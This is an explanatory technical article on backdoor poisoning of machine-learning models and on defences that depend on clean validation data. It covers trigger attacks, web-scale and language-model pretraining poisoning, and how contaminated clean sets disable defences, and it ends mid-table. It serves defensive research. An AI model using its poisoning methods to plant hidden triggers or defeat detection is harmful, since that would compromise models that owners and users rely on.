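# Backdoor defences that rely on clean validation data when the attacker can see that data

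## What is a backdoor, and what data can an attacker see or change?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017 and have since proposed a large number of defences. Many need a clean set, a small collection of examples that the defender assumes is free of tampering. How far the defender can rely on this set depends on where it came from and what the attacker could see or change before the defender obtained it.

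### A backdoored picture classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary neural network trained on the unaltered training pictures labelled 93.65% of the test pictures correctly.

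Suppose an attacker can change the 50,000 training pictures before someone else trains a classifier on them. The attacker takes 2,500 pictures, 5% of the total, from the nine classes other than aeroplane, adds the same small patch of pixels to the corner of each, and changes each label to "aeroplane". The patch is the trigger, aeroplane is the target class, and 5% is the poisoning rate. After normal training, the classifier still recognises cats, but it labels a cat with the patch in the corner as an aeroplane. This kind of attack is named after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of American street signs. The street sign classifier mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign.

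The training procedure needs no change for this to work. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as a sum of two parts:

total loss = (errors on the clean examples) + (errors on the poisoned examples, measured against the target class)

A large network can make both parts small at once. It learns what aeroplanes and cats look like from the clean examples, and learns to link the patch with "aeroplane" from the poisoned ones. The link is easy to learn because the patch and the label are the same in all 2,500 poisoned pictures. Gu and colleagues describe the result as two networks combined into one, where the first classifies the picture and the second overrides that answer when it detects the trigger.

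The poisoned pictures make up 5% of the training set but a third of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class, so after the attack 7,500 pictures carry the label "aeroplane", and 2,500 of them have the patch. For this reason, Guo and colleagues use a separate symbol for the poisoning rate within a class. A reader comparing two papers has to check which rate each one reports.

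Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (triggered non-aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane") ÷ (all triggered non-aeroplanes)

Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of the ASR calculation. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each of its ten classes, so the denominator here is 9,000. If the 1,000 aeroplanes counted, a model with no backdoor would start with an ASR of nearly 10%, because it would correctly label most patched aeroplanes "aeroplane". Wu and colleagues add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. It matters after a defence has been applied, because a repaired model may stop calling the patched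 cat an aeroplane and call it a frog instead.

Attacks of this sort usually succeed. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured an attack success rate of 97.4% for a BadNets attack with a 5% poisoning rate on a dataset of German traffic signs, with no defence in place. The trigger need not be visible to the eye. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on CIFAR-10 that hid its pattern in the least significant bit of each pixel value. It reached a 96.6% success rate at a 4% poisoning rate without reducing the model's accuracy on clean images.

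The attack with the relabelled cats is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned examples carry a wrong label. Anyone who opened the files would find 2,500 pictures of cats, ships and horses labelled "aeroplane". In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so the attacker can put the trigger only on pictures of aeroplanes. There are 5,000 of those, so 2,500 poisoned examples would take up half the class. A clean-label attack is harder to carry out, because the picture's own content already predicts the label and the model learns the patch less readily, but it is also harder to notice. Guo and colleagues point out that a trainer who inspects the data will easily spot most mislabelled examples. They therefore expect an attacker who only supplies data to a watchful trainer to keep the labels correct and the trigger faint.

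### Why good validation accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Practitioners normally divide their data into three splits. They use the training split to learn the model's weights. They keep the validation split out of training and use it to choose settings and check whether the model is good enough to use. They use the test split only at the end, for a final measurement. CIFAR-10 comes with only training and test images, so anyone who wants a validation split has to take it from one of those.

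A defence's clean set is the benign examples that a user needs to look for a backdoor or remove one. Guo and colleagues distinguish these from the benign examples that a user needs to measure accuracy. In practice the same images are often used for both, and many papers call the clean set a "clean validation set".

Gu and colleagues describe the check that most users would think of first. A user has someone else train a model, tests it on a held-out validation set, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold. The threshold may come from experience with the task, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract. A backdoored model passes this check because the check doesn't test the backdoor. If none of the validation pictures has the patch, two models that agree on every unpatched picture get the same score, even if they respond differently to patched ones.

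Real attacks lower clean accuracy slightly, but seldom enough to notice. Guo and colleagues report that in the original experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored model lost 0.17 percentage points of clean accuracy while its ASR exceeded 99%. Gu and colleagues found a loss of less than one point for street signs. A user would struggle to detect a loss of 0.17 points with 2,500 held-out CIFAR-10 pictures. At an accuracy of around 94%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about half a point, roughly three times the loss. The user also has no backdoor-free copy of the model to compare with.

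The check gets worse if the validation split comes from the poisoned data, because the backdoored model can then score higher than a model without the backdoor. Suppose the user sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures at random. About 250 of them will be patched pictures labelled "aeroplane". The backdoored model predicts that label for nearly all of them, which counts as correct, and scores about 94%. A model without the backdoor would classify a patched cat as a cat, which counts as an error, and would score about 89%.

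### Seeing data, changing data and training the model

An attacker can have three kinds of access when a defender relies on a clean set. With read access, the attacker knows which examples are in the clean set but cannot change them. With write access, the attacker can place altered examples in the data from which the defender draws the clean set. With training access, the attacker trains all or part of the model before the defender receives it. Ordinary ways of getting data can give an attacker read access without write access, or the reverse, but papers often combine the two and treat data as either safe or compromised.

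A defender may take the clean set from a public benchmark, such as the official CIFAR-10 test pictures. Anyone can download the same files, so the attacker may know every pixel of the clean set. If the defender has a faithful copy, the attacker has read access but not write access, and so cannot alter the pictures. The way researchers test defences gives the attacker a weaker form of this access. Wu and colleagues give the defences that work by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) a clean set made of 5% of the training data, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. An attacker who has poisoned that training data must have had access to the pool from which the 2,500 are drawn, even if the exact draw remains unknown.

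When a defender scrapes data from the web, an attacker who has planted pictures there has write access to the clean set but can't know which pictures the defender will choose. Zeng and colleagues note that a defender with a trusted source can easily assemble a clean set, but that more and more training data come entirely from the internet or from commercial vendors. A defender who relies on such data has to pick the clean set from the same untrusted pool. If 5% of the pool is poisoned and the defender draws 2,500 examples at random, about 125 will be poisoned, and neither side knows which.

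A publisher who supplies both the training and validation splits can read and change all the data. Holding out the validation split doesn't give the defender independent data, because the same publisher prepared both splits. A vendor who sells a dataset with a ready-made test split has the same access, as does an intruder who tampers with the publisher's files.

An attacker usually has training access when the victim downloads a model or outsources its training. An attacker who does the training can choose the data, the labels, the settings and even the loss function, which is why Guo and colleagues call this "full control" and reserve "partial control" for attackers who only supply data. Training access alone doesn't let the attacker see the clean set. For example, a company that publishes a face-recognition model may never have seen the photographs that a customer keeps for testing it.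 But one attacker can easily have several kinds of access. Gu and colleagues observe that models in online repositories typically come with training and validation datasets, and that a user can check a model's accuracy on the public validation data. Whoever uploaded the model can read those data too, and if they also prepared the data, they have all three kinds of access.

Read access and write access also need different remedies. A publisher can protect users from later tampering by releasing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Users can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard any file that doesn't match. This takes away the attacker's write access after publication, but it does nothing about poison already in the files. The attacker can also still download and read the files, which only keeping the clean set private would prevent.

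### What published threat models assume

A threat model specifies what the attacker and the defender can each know and do. Authors who define a backdoor in nearly the same way make quite different assumptions about the defender's data.

For outsourced training, Gu and colleagues let the attacker change anything about the training procedure, provided that the finished model has the agreed architecture and meets the accuracy threshold. Their attacker has no access to the user's validation set. Huster and Ekwedike (2021) make similar assumptions in *TOP*, which presents a method for detecting backdoors in finished models. Their attacker fully controls the training data and the training process but does not have the validation data. Their defender has only the model and a small validation set. Huster and Ekwedike presume this set is clean because the defender can check it by hand.

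These defences assume that the attacker has neither changed nor seen the validation data. Looking through a few hundred pictures may show that nobody has tampered with them, but it cannot show that the attacker has never seen them. Inspection is also weaker evidence against tampering than it seems, because it catches wrong labels and conspicuous patches, and a clean-label attack with a faint trigger avoids both.

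Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, give the attacker more freedom in most respects. Their attacker trains a backdoored model, can choose any trigger and misbehaviour, and uploads the model to an online repository. They argue that a defence is incomplete unless it copes with the broadest possible class of attacks. But the attacker's freedom does not extend to the defender's data. The user still tests the downloaded model on a small held-out validation set that is assumed to be clean.

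The same exemption appears throughout the literature, judging by *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. *SoK* sorts threat models by how much access the attacker and defender have. In the white-box case, both have full access to the model, the training process and the training data. In the black-box case, the defender can only feed the model inputs and observe its outputs, and the attacker can only influence it indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on road signs that somebody may later photograph for a dataset. Everything in between is grey-box. In all of these cases, even when the attacker has full access to the training data, *SoK* assumes that the defender has a clean holdout set that played no part in training, and describes this as a standard assumption. The defender uses the holdout to measure clean accuracy and as a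 reference for spotting anomalies.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, assume an attacker who can modify a third-party training set in any way before releasing it but knows nothing else, such as the architecture or loss function the victim will use. The defender controls the training but has no other examples and does not know whether the data are poisoned. Their method therefore needs no clean set. It traps the backdoor in a side branch of the network and then discards the branch. To use a clean-set defence, a defender in this position would have to build the clean set from data that the attacker could already have changed.

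| Threat model | What the attacker controls | Defender's clean data | Attacker's access to those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, outsourced training | Training data and procedure | Held-out validation set | None |
| Gu and colleagues, downloaded model | Training data and procedure | Public or private validation set | Read, if the set is public |
| Huster and Ekwedike | Training data and procedure | Small validation set, open to inspection by hand | None |
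| Veldanda and Garg | Training data, labels and the uploaded model | Small held-out set | Not stated; clean by assumption |
| Abad and colleagues | Anything from indirect influence to full access | Clean holdout in every case | Not stated; clean by assumption |
| Zeng and colleagues | Part of an untrusted data source | A subset that the defender must find in that source | Write |
| Zhu and colleagues | The whole training set | None | Write, for anything drawn from the training set |

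This list almost leaves out attackers who can read data but not change it. Gu and colleagues only imply this case when they mention public validation sets. Yet every attacker has this access when the victim takes a clean set from a well-known benchmark, and researchers test most defences on these benchmarks.

### Whether anyone can poison a public dataset

Researchers long assumed that an attacker could get altered examples into the datasets people actually use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ten large datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers often distribute such a dataset as a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated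 that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, and the older ones were the most exposed.

The attacker in this scenario knows what is in the dataset because the list of addresses is public. They can replace some of the pictures but cannot change the captions or add new addresses. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and recommended hashes of the kind described above. Six of the ten datasets adopted them, so attackers have fewer opportunities to replace pictures this way than they had in 2023.

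Language models learn from text collected on a still larger scale, where the percentage of poisoned data is a poor guide to the danger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It took 250 documents, as 100 were not enough, to implant the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a crude effect, chosen because it is easy to measure during training. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training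 on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Even so, the result suggests that an attack depends less on what share of the web the attacker controls than on whether a few hundred poisoned documents can get into the training text.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which developers build most training sets for language models. They found that 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these gives about 0.13% of all documents,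 roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training set. An attacker would therefore have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Text in web advertisements hardly ever got through, because it does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. An attacker who posts comments has only write access and does not know which pages the crawler will collect.

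*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from outside the laboratory. It traced the output of tools that opponents of generative AI run to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites. Most came from "tarpits", which serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages, and 14 came from a service that supplies plausible text and code with deliberate errors. One tarpit page had entered FineWeb, a published training dataset. When Zhang and colleagues ran the service's code through a public filtering pipeline, the pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although two-thirds of the samples they checked by hand contained errors.

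These documents are general sabotage rather than backdoors with a trigger, and 14 is far fewer than 250. But they did get through, and because the filters judged form rather than correctness, there is little reason to think a well-written poisoned example would fare worse. Even a low poisoning rate can contaminate a supposedly clean set. If an attacker poisons 0.01% of the data, which would once have cost $60, a defender who draws 2,500 examples at random has about a 22% chance of including at least one altered example.

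## How do defences use a clean set?

The main families of defence use a clean set in four ways, all indirect, because the set contains no triggers and so can't show what the backdoor looks like. Defenders use it to learn what is normal, such as how strongly each part of a network responds to ordinary pictures. They add suspected trigger patterns to clean pictures and record how the model responds. They use the clean examples to preserve the model's accuracy while they alter it, and to set the thresholds beyond which an input or a model counts as suspicious. Most defences use the same examples for several of these purposes at once.

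### Repairing a backdoored model

Fine-tuning on the clean set is the simplest repair. Training on that set does not reinforce the link between the patch and "aeroplane", so the defender hopes the link will fade.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Many image networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. A neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on every clean picture, so its weights don't affect the loss on clean examples and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. In a speech-recognition test, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate only from 77% to 44%. For an attack on traffic-sign recognition that counted any wrong answer as a success, the rate fell from 99% to 92%.

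Fine-Pruning removes these neurons first. The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation (output) of each neuron in one of the later layers, then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy on the clean set after each deletion. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next deletions disable the backdoor. The defender stops when accuracy starts to fall, because the deletions have then reached neurons that the ordinary task needs. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. The defender uses the clean set as a reference for ranking the neurons and as a safeguard for deciding when to stop.

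Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate. Pruning alone had cut the ASR of the ordinary speech attack to 13% with a 4% loss of accuracy, but achieving the same result against the new attack reduced accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning does change neurons that respond to clean inputs, however, and the full method reduced the new attack's ASR to zero. The attacker never saw the defender's validation set, but could identify the neurons that clean inputs activate by using clean training data of the same kind.

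The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also makes a large difference to fine-tuning. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that a high rate makes a model forget the trigger while a low one preserves accuracy, so they alternated between the two. On one BadNets model, 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1%, whereas three passes with the alternating rate reduced it to 9.6%. However, they assume that a user who deploys a model as downloaded can get a clean version of its entire training set, because such datasets are usually public, which means that an attacker can usually get the same files.

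Fine-tuning never shows the model a trigger. I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) makes one up and trains the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the repair as a min-max problem:

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the clean pictures and yᵢ their correct labels, f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is the loss, and C limits the size of the pattern δ. The inner step searches for the single pattern that raises the loss most when added to every clean picture. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the right labels despite the pattern. The shared pattern resembles a backdoor trigger, which also has to work on any input. The defender needn't guess the target class, because the inner step searches for a pattern that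 causes wrong answers of any kind.

The worst pattern changes whenever the weights do, and I-BAU takes this into account when it updates them:

update direction = (effect of θ on the loss with δ fixed) + (effect of θ on δ) × (effect of δ on the loss)

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets attack from 98.3% to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 percentage points. A simpler method, which alternated between an off-the-shelf pattern search and retraining, gave erratic results over 20 runs.

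Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a repaired linear model will fail on new pictures with a trigger. The bound is the error rate on the patched clean set plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the clean set. The proof assumes that the clean set is a random sample from the same source as future inputs, so it doesn't guarantee the bound if an attacker has altered some of the examples, however large n is.

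### Reconstructing the trigger

I-BAU doesn't try to recover the attacker's actual trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, do, and use the result both to detect a backdoor and to remove it. For each class t, the defender searches for a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ to put there. A patched picture is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and the search minimises

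average over clean x of loss(f(patched x), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the patched pictures to class t. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the patch small. Without a backdoor, it takes a large patch to make the model classify cats, ships and horses as frogs. But if a backdoor has aeroplane as its target class, a few pixels in the corner are enough to make the model classify them all as aeroplanes. The search needs many clean pictures because a patch that fools the model on one of them may only exploit a quirk of that picture.

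An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. Suppose the mask for aeroplane has size 9 and the masks for the other nine classes have sizes 82, 88, 93, 97, 101, 104, 110, 115 and 121. The median of all ten is 99, and the median distance from it is 11, which is multiplied by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 to give 16.3. Neural Cleanse treats a class as suspicious if its mask size is below the median by more than 2 times this corrected distance. Aeroplane is below it by 90, or 5.5 times the corrected distance. To repair the model, the defender adds the reconstructed patch to clean pictures and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels.

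The outlier test works only if most classes have no backdoor. When Zeng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on an attack that targeted all ten classes, the attack success rate was 83%, compared with 85% without a defence. The search also looks for a small, fixed patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like this miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

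### Limiting activations and testing inputs

A trigger has to overrule everything else in the picture, and it often does so by producing unusually large activations. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, put a ceiling on each activation and leave the weights alone. Their method, MMAC, chooses the ceilings to minimise

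(average squared change in the model's scores on clean pictures) + λ × (largest margin that any input can reach, averaged over the classes)

The margin is the gap between the model's score for one class and its score for the runner-up. The first term uses the clean set as a reference and penalises ceilings that change the model's output on ordinary pictures. The second needs no clean pictures, since the defender finds high-margin inputs by searching from random starting points. The defender also uses accuracy on the clean set to balance the two terms. While it stays above a chosen level, such as 95%, the defender raises λ to tighten the ceilings, and when it drops below that level, the defender lowers λ.

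MMAC reduced the average ASR of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 2.2%. It did less well against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole picture, where the ASR averaged 26.2% and varied widely from one model to the next. For this reason the paper adds a test for individual inputs, MMDF, which compares the margin before and after the ceilings apply:

S = (margin in the original model) − (margin in the model with ceilings)

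The ceilings should barely affect a clean picture, so S should be small. A triggered picture should lose much of its margin, which makes S large. The defender computes S for every clean picture, fits a bell curve to the values, and flags any later input whose S is so high that, according to the curve, fewer than 0.5% of clean pictures would reach it. This reduced the attack success rate for the chessboard trigger to 0.45%.

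STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is designed for models already in use and needs no access to the model beyond its predictions. It blends many copies of each incoming picture with different clean pictures. A cat blended with a ship, a frog and a truck should get a variety of labels. A cat with the patch in the corner should be labelled an aeroplane nearly every time, because the trigger survives the blending and works on any picture. STRIP measures the variety as entropy, which for ten classes runs from zero, when the label never changes, to 3.3 bits, when all ten are equally likely. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the procedure to other kinds of input. In both versions, the defender flags an input whose entropy falls below a threshold, which must be set from the entropies of inputs known to be clean. STRIP therefore uses clean pictures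 both for blending and for setting the threshold.

### Screening models and training data

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, judge the model as a whole. Their method, MNTD, uses the clean set to train many small comparison models. The defender trains some on the clean examples as they are, with different random starting weights, and the others on copies poisoned with a wide variety of made-up triggers. The defender then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a handful of test inputs, and optimises those inputs at the same time. Finally, the defender runs the suspect model on those inputs and passes its outputs to the classifier.

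The comparison models can be much less accurate than the suspect model, so training them takes little data. Xu and colleagues used a clean set 2% as large as the suspect model's training set and assumed that the two shared no examples. Their detector, MNTD, reached an average AUC of 97% with ten test inputs, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time.

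Other defences look for poisoned examples in a training set. The frequency detector relies on the fine-grained traces that many triggers leave in a picture. These traces are rare in natural photographs and easier to see once the picture has been broken down into coarse and fine patterns. The defender trains a classifier on clean pictures and on copies with simulated tampering, then applies it to the training set.

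Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, train a detector network with two opposed aims:

minimise (average loss on the clean set) − (average loss on the untrusted training set)

The defender alternates between lowering the loss on a few clean examples and raising it on a few untrusted ones. Most of the untrusted examples are clean and resemble the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects the poisoned examples, so they end up with a high loss. The clean set can be unlabelled because the loss in the first step is the variance of the network's scores across the classes, which doesn't depend on labels.

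If poisoned examples are rare, the upward step acts almost entirely on clean ones and doesn't separate the two groups. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop, in which a small network learns to tell the clean set from the untrusted data using features from a model trained on the poisoned dataset. The upward step then uses only the examples that this network most confidently places in the untrusted data. To choose the final cut-off, the defender sets aside the half of the training set with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the rest, and removes the examples that this curve makes extremely unlikely. Unlike MMDF and STRIP, ASSET takes this cut-off from the untrusted data. This relies on Pan and colleagues' assumption that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the training set.

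MW-Net, a training method designed for wrong labels rather than triggers, keeps every example but gives each a weight between 0 and 1:

choose the weighting so that a model trained on Σ weightᵢ × lossᵢ has the lowest possible loss on the clean set

A small second network computes each training example's weight from its current loss. At each step, the defender makes a trial update of the main model, measures the loss on the clean set, and adjusts the weighting in the direction that would have lowered that loss. Examples gain weight if they would update the model in the same direction as the clean set, and lose weight if they would update it in the opposite direction. The clean set therefore influences the whole of training, even though it may be hundreds of times smaller than the training set.

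### How many clean examples a defence needs

| Defence | Jobs of the clean set | Typical size in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Reference, accuracy | 5% of the training data, up to all of it |
| Fine-Pruning | Reference, accuracy | 5% of the training data |
| I-BAU | Carrier, accuracy | 100 to 5,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Carrier, accuracy | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| MMAC and MMDF | Reference, accuracy, threshold | About 500 |
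| MNTD | Reference, carrier | 2% of the training data, or 1,000 |
| Frequency detector | Reference, carrier | 100 |
| ASSET | Reference | 1,000, unlabelled |
| MW-Net | Reference | 100 |
| STRIP | Carrier, threshold | One picture per blended copy, plus those for the threshold |

The MMAC paper lists 50 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100. These are probably numbers per class, which would give 500 images in each case, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. At the upper end, *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a defence called De-Pois that treats 20% of the training data as verified, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. De-Pois's accuracy at detecting poison fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%.

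Most of these sizes are choices that researchers made for their tests, and few papers look for the minimum. Zeng and colleagues did vary the size, for an attack on CIFAR-10 that used a watermark as the trigger. Without a defence, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an ASR of nearly 100%. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent:

| Clean pictures | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
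|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 81.6 / 99.9 | 81.8 / 6.0 | 83.6 / 3.4 |
| 2,500 | 81.4 / 99.6 | 78.4 / 6.5 | 82.2 / 7.0 |
| 500 | 78.1 / 85.7 | 78.2 / 25.7 | 80.1 / 5.2 |
| 100 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 84.1 / 99.9 | 76.9 / 4.0 |

Neural Cleanse needed somewhere between 500 and 2,500 clean images to work well, and with 100 it had no effect. I-BAU removed the backdoor at every clean-set size tested, but with 100 images it lowered accuracy by eight points. Fine-Pruning failed even with 5,000 images, so a shortage of data does not explain its failure here.

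Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that can send an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, depending on the trigger. They poisoned 2,000 of about 1.28 million training images (0.16%) and reached an attack success rate of 80.1%. They then tested four defences, including fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, giving them 1% of the clean data (about 12,800 images) and stopping any that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%. None reduced the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points. Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning within the same accuracy limit took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images.

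This is one attack on one kind of network, and fine-tuning is among the weaker repairs. The gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also narrows when measured in pictures per class. Forty per cent of ImageNet is about 512 pictures per class, close to the 500 per class in I-BAU's standard set of 5,000 for CIFAR-10. One per cent of ImageNet is only 13 per class. If a defence has to cover every class that an attacker might target, the clean set should grow with the number of classes, so a fixed size such as 1,000 is hard to interpret without knowing that number.

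Newer work on smaller datasets uses far fewer examples. SAGE, a defence by Han and colleagues, screens the CIFAR-10 training set with 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each class and two known to be poisoned. A feature extractor trained on other images measures how similar each training picture is to these 22, and the defender discards a picture if its similarity to the poisoned pair outweighs its similarity to the clean ones. Against clean-label attacks that use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures and discarded no more than 2% of the training set. It was less effective against clean-label backdoors, where it reduced the ASR from 91% to 13% in the best case and from 94% to 46% in the worst. Here too, coverage of the classes mattered more than the number of clean examples. When the clean examples were not balanced across classes, SAGE discarded 1,500 to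 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200.

SAGE needs fewer clean examples, but it also needs two poisoned images that someone has already identified. Han and colleagues did not test it on a universal backdoor or on the full ImageNet, so no result from these methods yet directly challenges the 40% figure.

### What an attacker could damage

These mechanisms suggest what should go wrong when an attacker can see or alter the clean set. The experiments in later sections test the predictions below.

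Write access should do the most obvious harm when the defender uses the clean set to check that a repair preserves accuracy. In the earlier example, 250 of the 5,000 held-out pictures carried the patch, so a model without the backdoor scored five points lower than one with it. A defender who stops pruning when accuracy has dropped four points would therefore stop while a fifth of the patched pictures still triggered the backdoor, and the fine-tuning that follows would teach the model the backdoor again. Clean-label poison should interfere less with the stopping rule, because a repaired model still classifies those pictures correctly.

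When a defence uses the clean set as a reference for normal behaviour, triggered examples in the set make the backdoor look normal. The number of triggered examples needed should depend on how the defence uses the set. Fine-Pruning averages activations over the whole set, so a few triggered pictures would raise a backdoor neuron's average only a little. In ASSET, triggered examples in the clean set would have their loss pushed down as well as up, which would shrink the separation that the method depends on. MW-Net should be vulnerable because it uses very few clean examples to steer a large amount of training. One wrong label in a clean set of 100 has as much influence as 500 wrong labels in a set of 50,000.

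When a defence adds candidate triggers to clean pictures, any poisoned pictures among them should do less harm during the search for a trigger than during the repair. In Neural Cleanse's search for the aeroplane patch, the model already classifies a picture containing the real trigger as an aeroplane, whatever the candidate patch looks like, so the picture hardly affects the result. During repair, training on the same picture with the label "aeroplane" teaches the model the backdoor. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues note that both Neural Cleanse and I-BAU add the candidate trigger to only part of the clean set when they fine-tune, and that I-BAU adds it to fewer examples. I-BAU would therefore have fewer corrective examples to counteract the poisoned ones, which should make it the more fragile of the two.

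Thresholds should be very sensitive to contamination at the edge of the distribution. Suppose a STRIP user sets the boundary at the lowest 1% of entropies in the clean set. If 2% of that set carries the trigger, the boundary falls in the middle of the triggered inputs' values, and about half of all later triggered inputs get through. The cut-off from MMDF's bell curve would move more gradually. If S has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, the cut-off is about 2.6. Five triggered pictures among 500, each with an S of 20, would raise it to about 5.9. An input with an S of 20 would still be flagged, but one with an S of 5 would pass.

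Read access alone changes none of these calculations, because the clean set stays clean. It helps attackers only to the extent that they learn more from the exact examples than from similar data, and the attack on Fine-Pruning suggests that they can already learn a good deal from similar data. The advantage should therefore be small when the clean set is large and typical. It should grow when the set is small, because the defender's measurements then depend more on which pictures the set happens to contain. With 500 clean inputs, for example, a boundary meant to reject 1% of clean traffic will typically reject between 0.6% and 1.4%. An attacker who can see the set can calculate the boundary exactly instead of leaving a margin for that uncertainty. Training access would add to the danger, since an attacker who also trains the model could make it behave well on those particular pictures.

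## What happens when poisoned examples enter the clean set?

A few poisoned examples in the clean set can disable a defence. Most published tests can't show this, because researchers build the clean set from data they know to be pure. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran five defences twice, first with a pure clean set and then with one containing a known number of poisoned examples.

### Five defences with a contaminated clean set

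The frequency detector had to find BadNets images in CIFAR-10, and MNTD had to tell backdoored handwritten-digit classifiers from clean ones. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse had to repair a traffic-sign classifier with a BadNets backdoor. MW-Net had to handle a CIFAR-10 training set that had no triggers but had 20% of its labels randomly wrong.

In the table, the baseline is random guessing for the two detectors and no defence for the other three.

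| Defence | Clean set | Measure | Baseline | Pure set | Contaminated set | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Share of poison found | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 (1%) |
| MNTD | 1,000 | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 (1%) |
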